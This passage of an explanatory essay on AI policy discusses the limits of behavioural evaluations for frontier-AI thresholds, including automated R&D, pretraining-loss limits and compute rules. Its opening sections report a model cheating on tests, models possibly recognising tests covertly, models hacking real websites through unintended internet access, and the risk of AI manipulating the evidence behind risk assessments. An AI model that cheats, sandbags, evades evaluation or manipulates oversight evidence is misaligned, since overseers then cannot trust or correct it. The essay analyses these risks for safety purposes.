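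AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and caught it cheating many times. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can recognise a test without writing that down, as Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggest it did.

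Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk assessment that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that the models' ability to recognise tests only partly undermined the assessment's conclusions. Its evidence included tests in which models were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions. Mowshowitz agrees that strong covert abilities are probably absent for now, but points out that a model with such abilities might also hide them in those tests. He finds some reassurance in the evidence from activations, but argues that if a model were dangerously misaligned, its ability to recognise tests would undermine the tests much more.

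A calculation supports his concern. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would recognise 90% of tests and misbehave in the rest, and that a safe model always behaves well.

- After one test with no misbehaviour, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 0.9%.
- After 50 such tests, it falls to about 0.005% if the model has an independent 10% chance of missing the signs of each test.
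- If all 50 share the same telltale signs, so that the model recognises either all of them or none, it stays at about 0.9%.

Adding more tests of the same kind may therefore achieve very little. Testers need to make their tests more realistic, watch how the model behaves in ordinary use, or find out from its internal activity whether it recognised the tests.

Someone also has to look at the records. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old records after events at OpenAI. The company now plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to check the logs. But it recognises in its policy that advanced systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence.

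The danger of sabotage depends on how a model is deployed as well as on its ability. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have some capacity for subterfuge. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it as an agent that helps to train its successor, so a test of the model alone can't distinguish these cases.

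### From research tasks to automated research

Policies on automated research depend on predicting how a model would do at work that nobody has fully tested. One of Anthropic's conditions is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Any system that could do the work within that limit would meet the condition, regardless of how it produced its answers, but Block's table would fail because it would be impossibly expensive.

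No short test covers everything a research team does. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system, "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But it was only 1.5 points ahead on a broad index of capability, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic had specialised the model for internal work. If so, the index may underestimate the model's usefulness for research, and the researcher test may not show whether the model could do the parts of the job it leaves out.

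Models have been much better at research tasks with quick, reliable feedback than at deciding which questions to pursue. A policy that extrapolates from the first kind of task to the second needs evidence that both depend on the same abilities. Inspecting how a model works could provide some of that evidence. A less ambitious option is to test the model on longer, more realistic projects, which would reduce the extrapolation.

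Anthropic's other condition largely avoids this problem by measuring the effect of automation directly. It applies if AI progress is at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Twice as fast" means that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two ordinary years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress would have to reach that in one year.

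Whether this has already happened is in dispute:

- **February 2026:** Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but found it increasingly difficult to be confident without subjective judgements. METR reviewed the company's risk report that month in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion.
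- **August 2026:** Anthropic decided that progress had not yet doubled, but was "less confident" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web reported that its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements.
- **November 2026:** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

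METR had also studied Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, that range would mean a yearly gain of anywhere from 17 to 729 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

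The two sides could agree on how the models behaved in tests and still disagree about how much AI had sped up progress. To settle this, they would need to know how fast progress would have been without AI, and how much of the increase came from extra staff or computing power. Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once but had not otherwise accelerated. The internal models made that argument hard to maintain.

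Much of the inspection these policies require therefore takes place inside the company rather than inside the model. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes new public measures, including the share of research led by AI. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so outsiders have good reason to check it.

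METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers have to trust METR's conclusions, much as readers of Shieber's transcripts have to trust whoever chose the questions.

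### A limit based on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a threshold based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Checking a model against this threshold would require neither a test of dangerous abilities nor an explanation of how the model works.

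OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the figures. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely next tokens would make a model this uncertain.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
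| Next range of capability in Pachocki's essay | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text, which is close to Mahoney's proposed test of intelligence.

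But as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Three OpenAI models had roughly the same loss but very different scores on a capability index: 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. Because each company measures loss on its own code, nobody can directly compare their figures.

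A company could also manipulate its model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways of slowing development.

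Pretraining loss is itself a measure of behaviour, since it scores a model's predictions. It is limited as a threshold because it describes the model before developers have finished training it. Testing the finished model would help, and Kaplan would also place outside evaluators inside companies, according to The Rupture Brief.

### Rules that depend on generality

Some rules apply to general ability itself. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that it had achieved AGI. The companies did not name a test for the panel to use in their public announcement. The panel could adopt Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and look for full marks in ten abilities, or adopt the definition in OpenAI's charter and look at economically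 valuable work.

Block's objection need not matter for a contract like this. The two companies could define AGI as passing a particular set of tests. If they later discovered that the system had looked up its answers, the contract would still determine who got the money. But a government could not rely on the panel's verdict to conclude that the system was safe or could do any particular job.

Lawmakers have set a much lower bar for generality than matching people. The EU's AI Act covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though officials can also consider other evidence, such as benchmark results. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

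These limits are easy to apply because they depend on a system's resources. A company can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, and an inspector can check it without testing the model. But a fixed limit becomes a poorer guide to ability as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that this efficiency has been improving somewhat faster than earlier studies found.

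| Policy use | Inference required | Is behaviour enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can help with a known kind of attack | From success in a realistic trial to success in the real world | Usually |
| Show that it can't | From failure in the tester's set-up to failure in any set-up an attacker could use | Only if elicitation was thorough, or the model fails at much easier tasks |
| Show that it won't commit sabotage | From tests it may recognise to situations where nobody is watching | No; reasoning, activations and records of ordinary use can help |
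| Decide whether it could replace researchers | From sample tasks to the whole job | Not with short tests; long trials of real work come closer |
| Decide whether AI has doubled the pace of research | From faster progress to its cause | No, but the missing evidence is mostly in company records |
| Limit pretraining loss | From prediction before further training to danger afterwards | Not without tests of the finished model |
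| Decide whether a law covers a model | From computation to ability and risk | Not needed to apply the rule, but useful for checking whether the limit still makes sense |
| Settle a contract about AGI | From the results to the agreed definition | Yes, if the contract defines AGI by performance |
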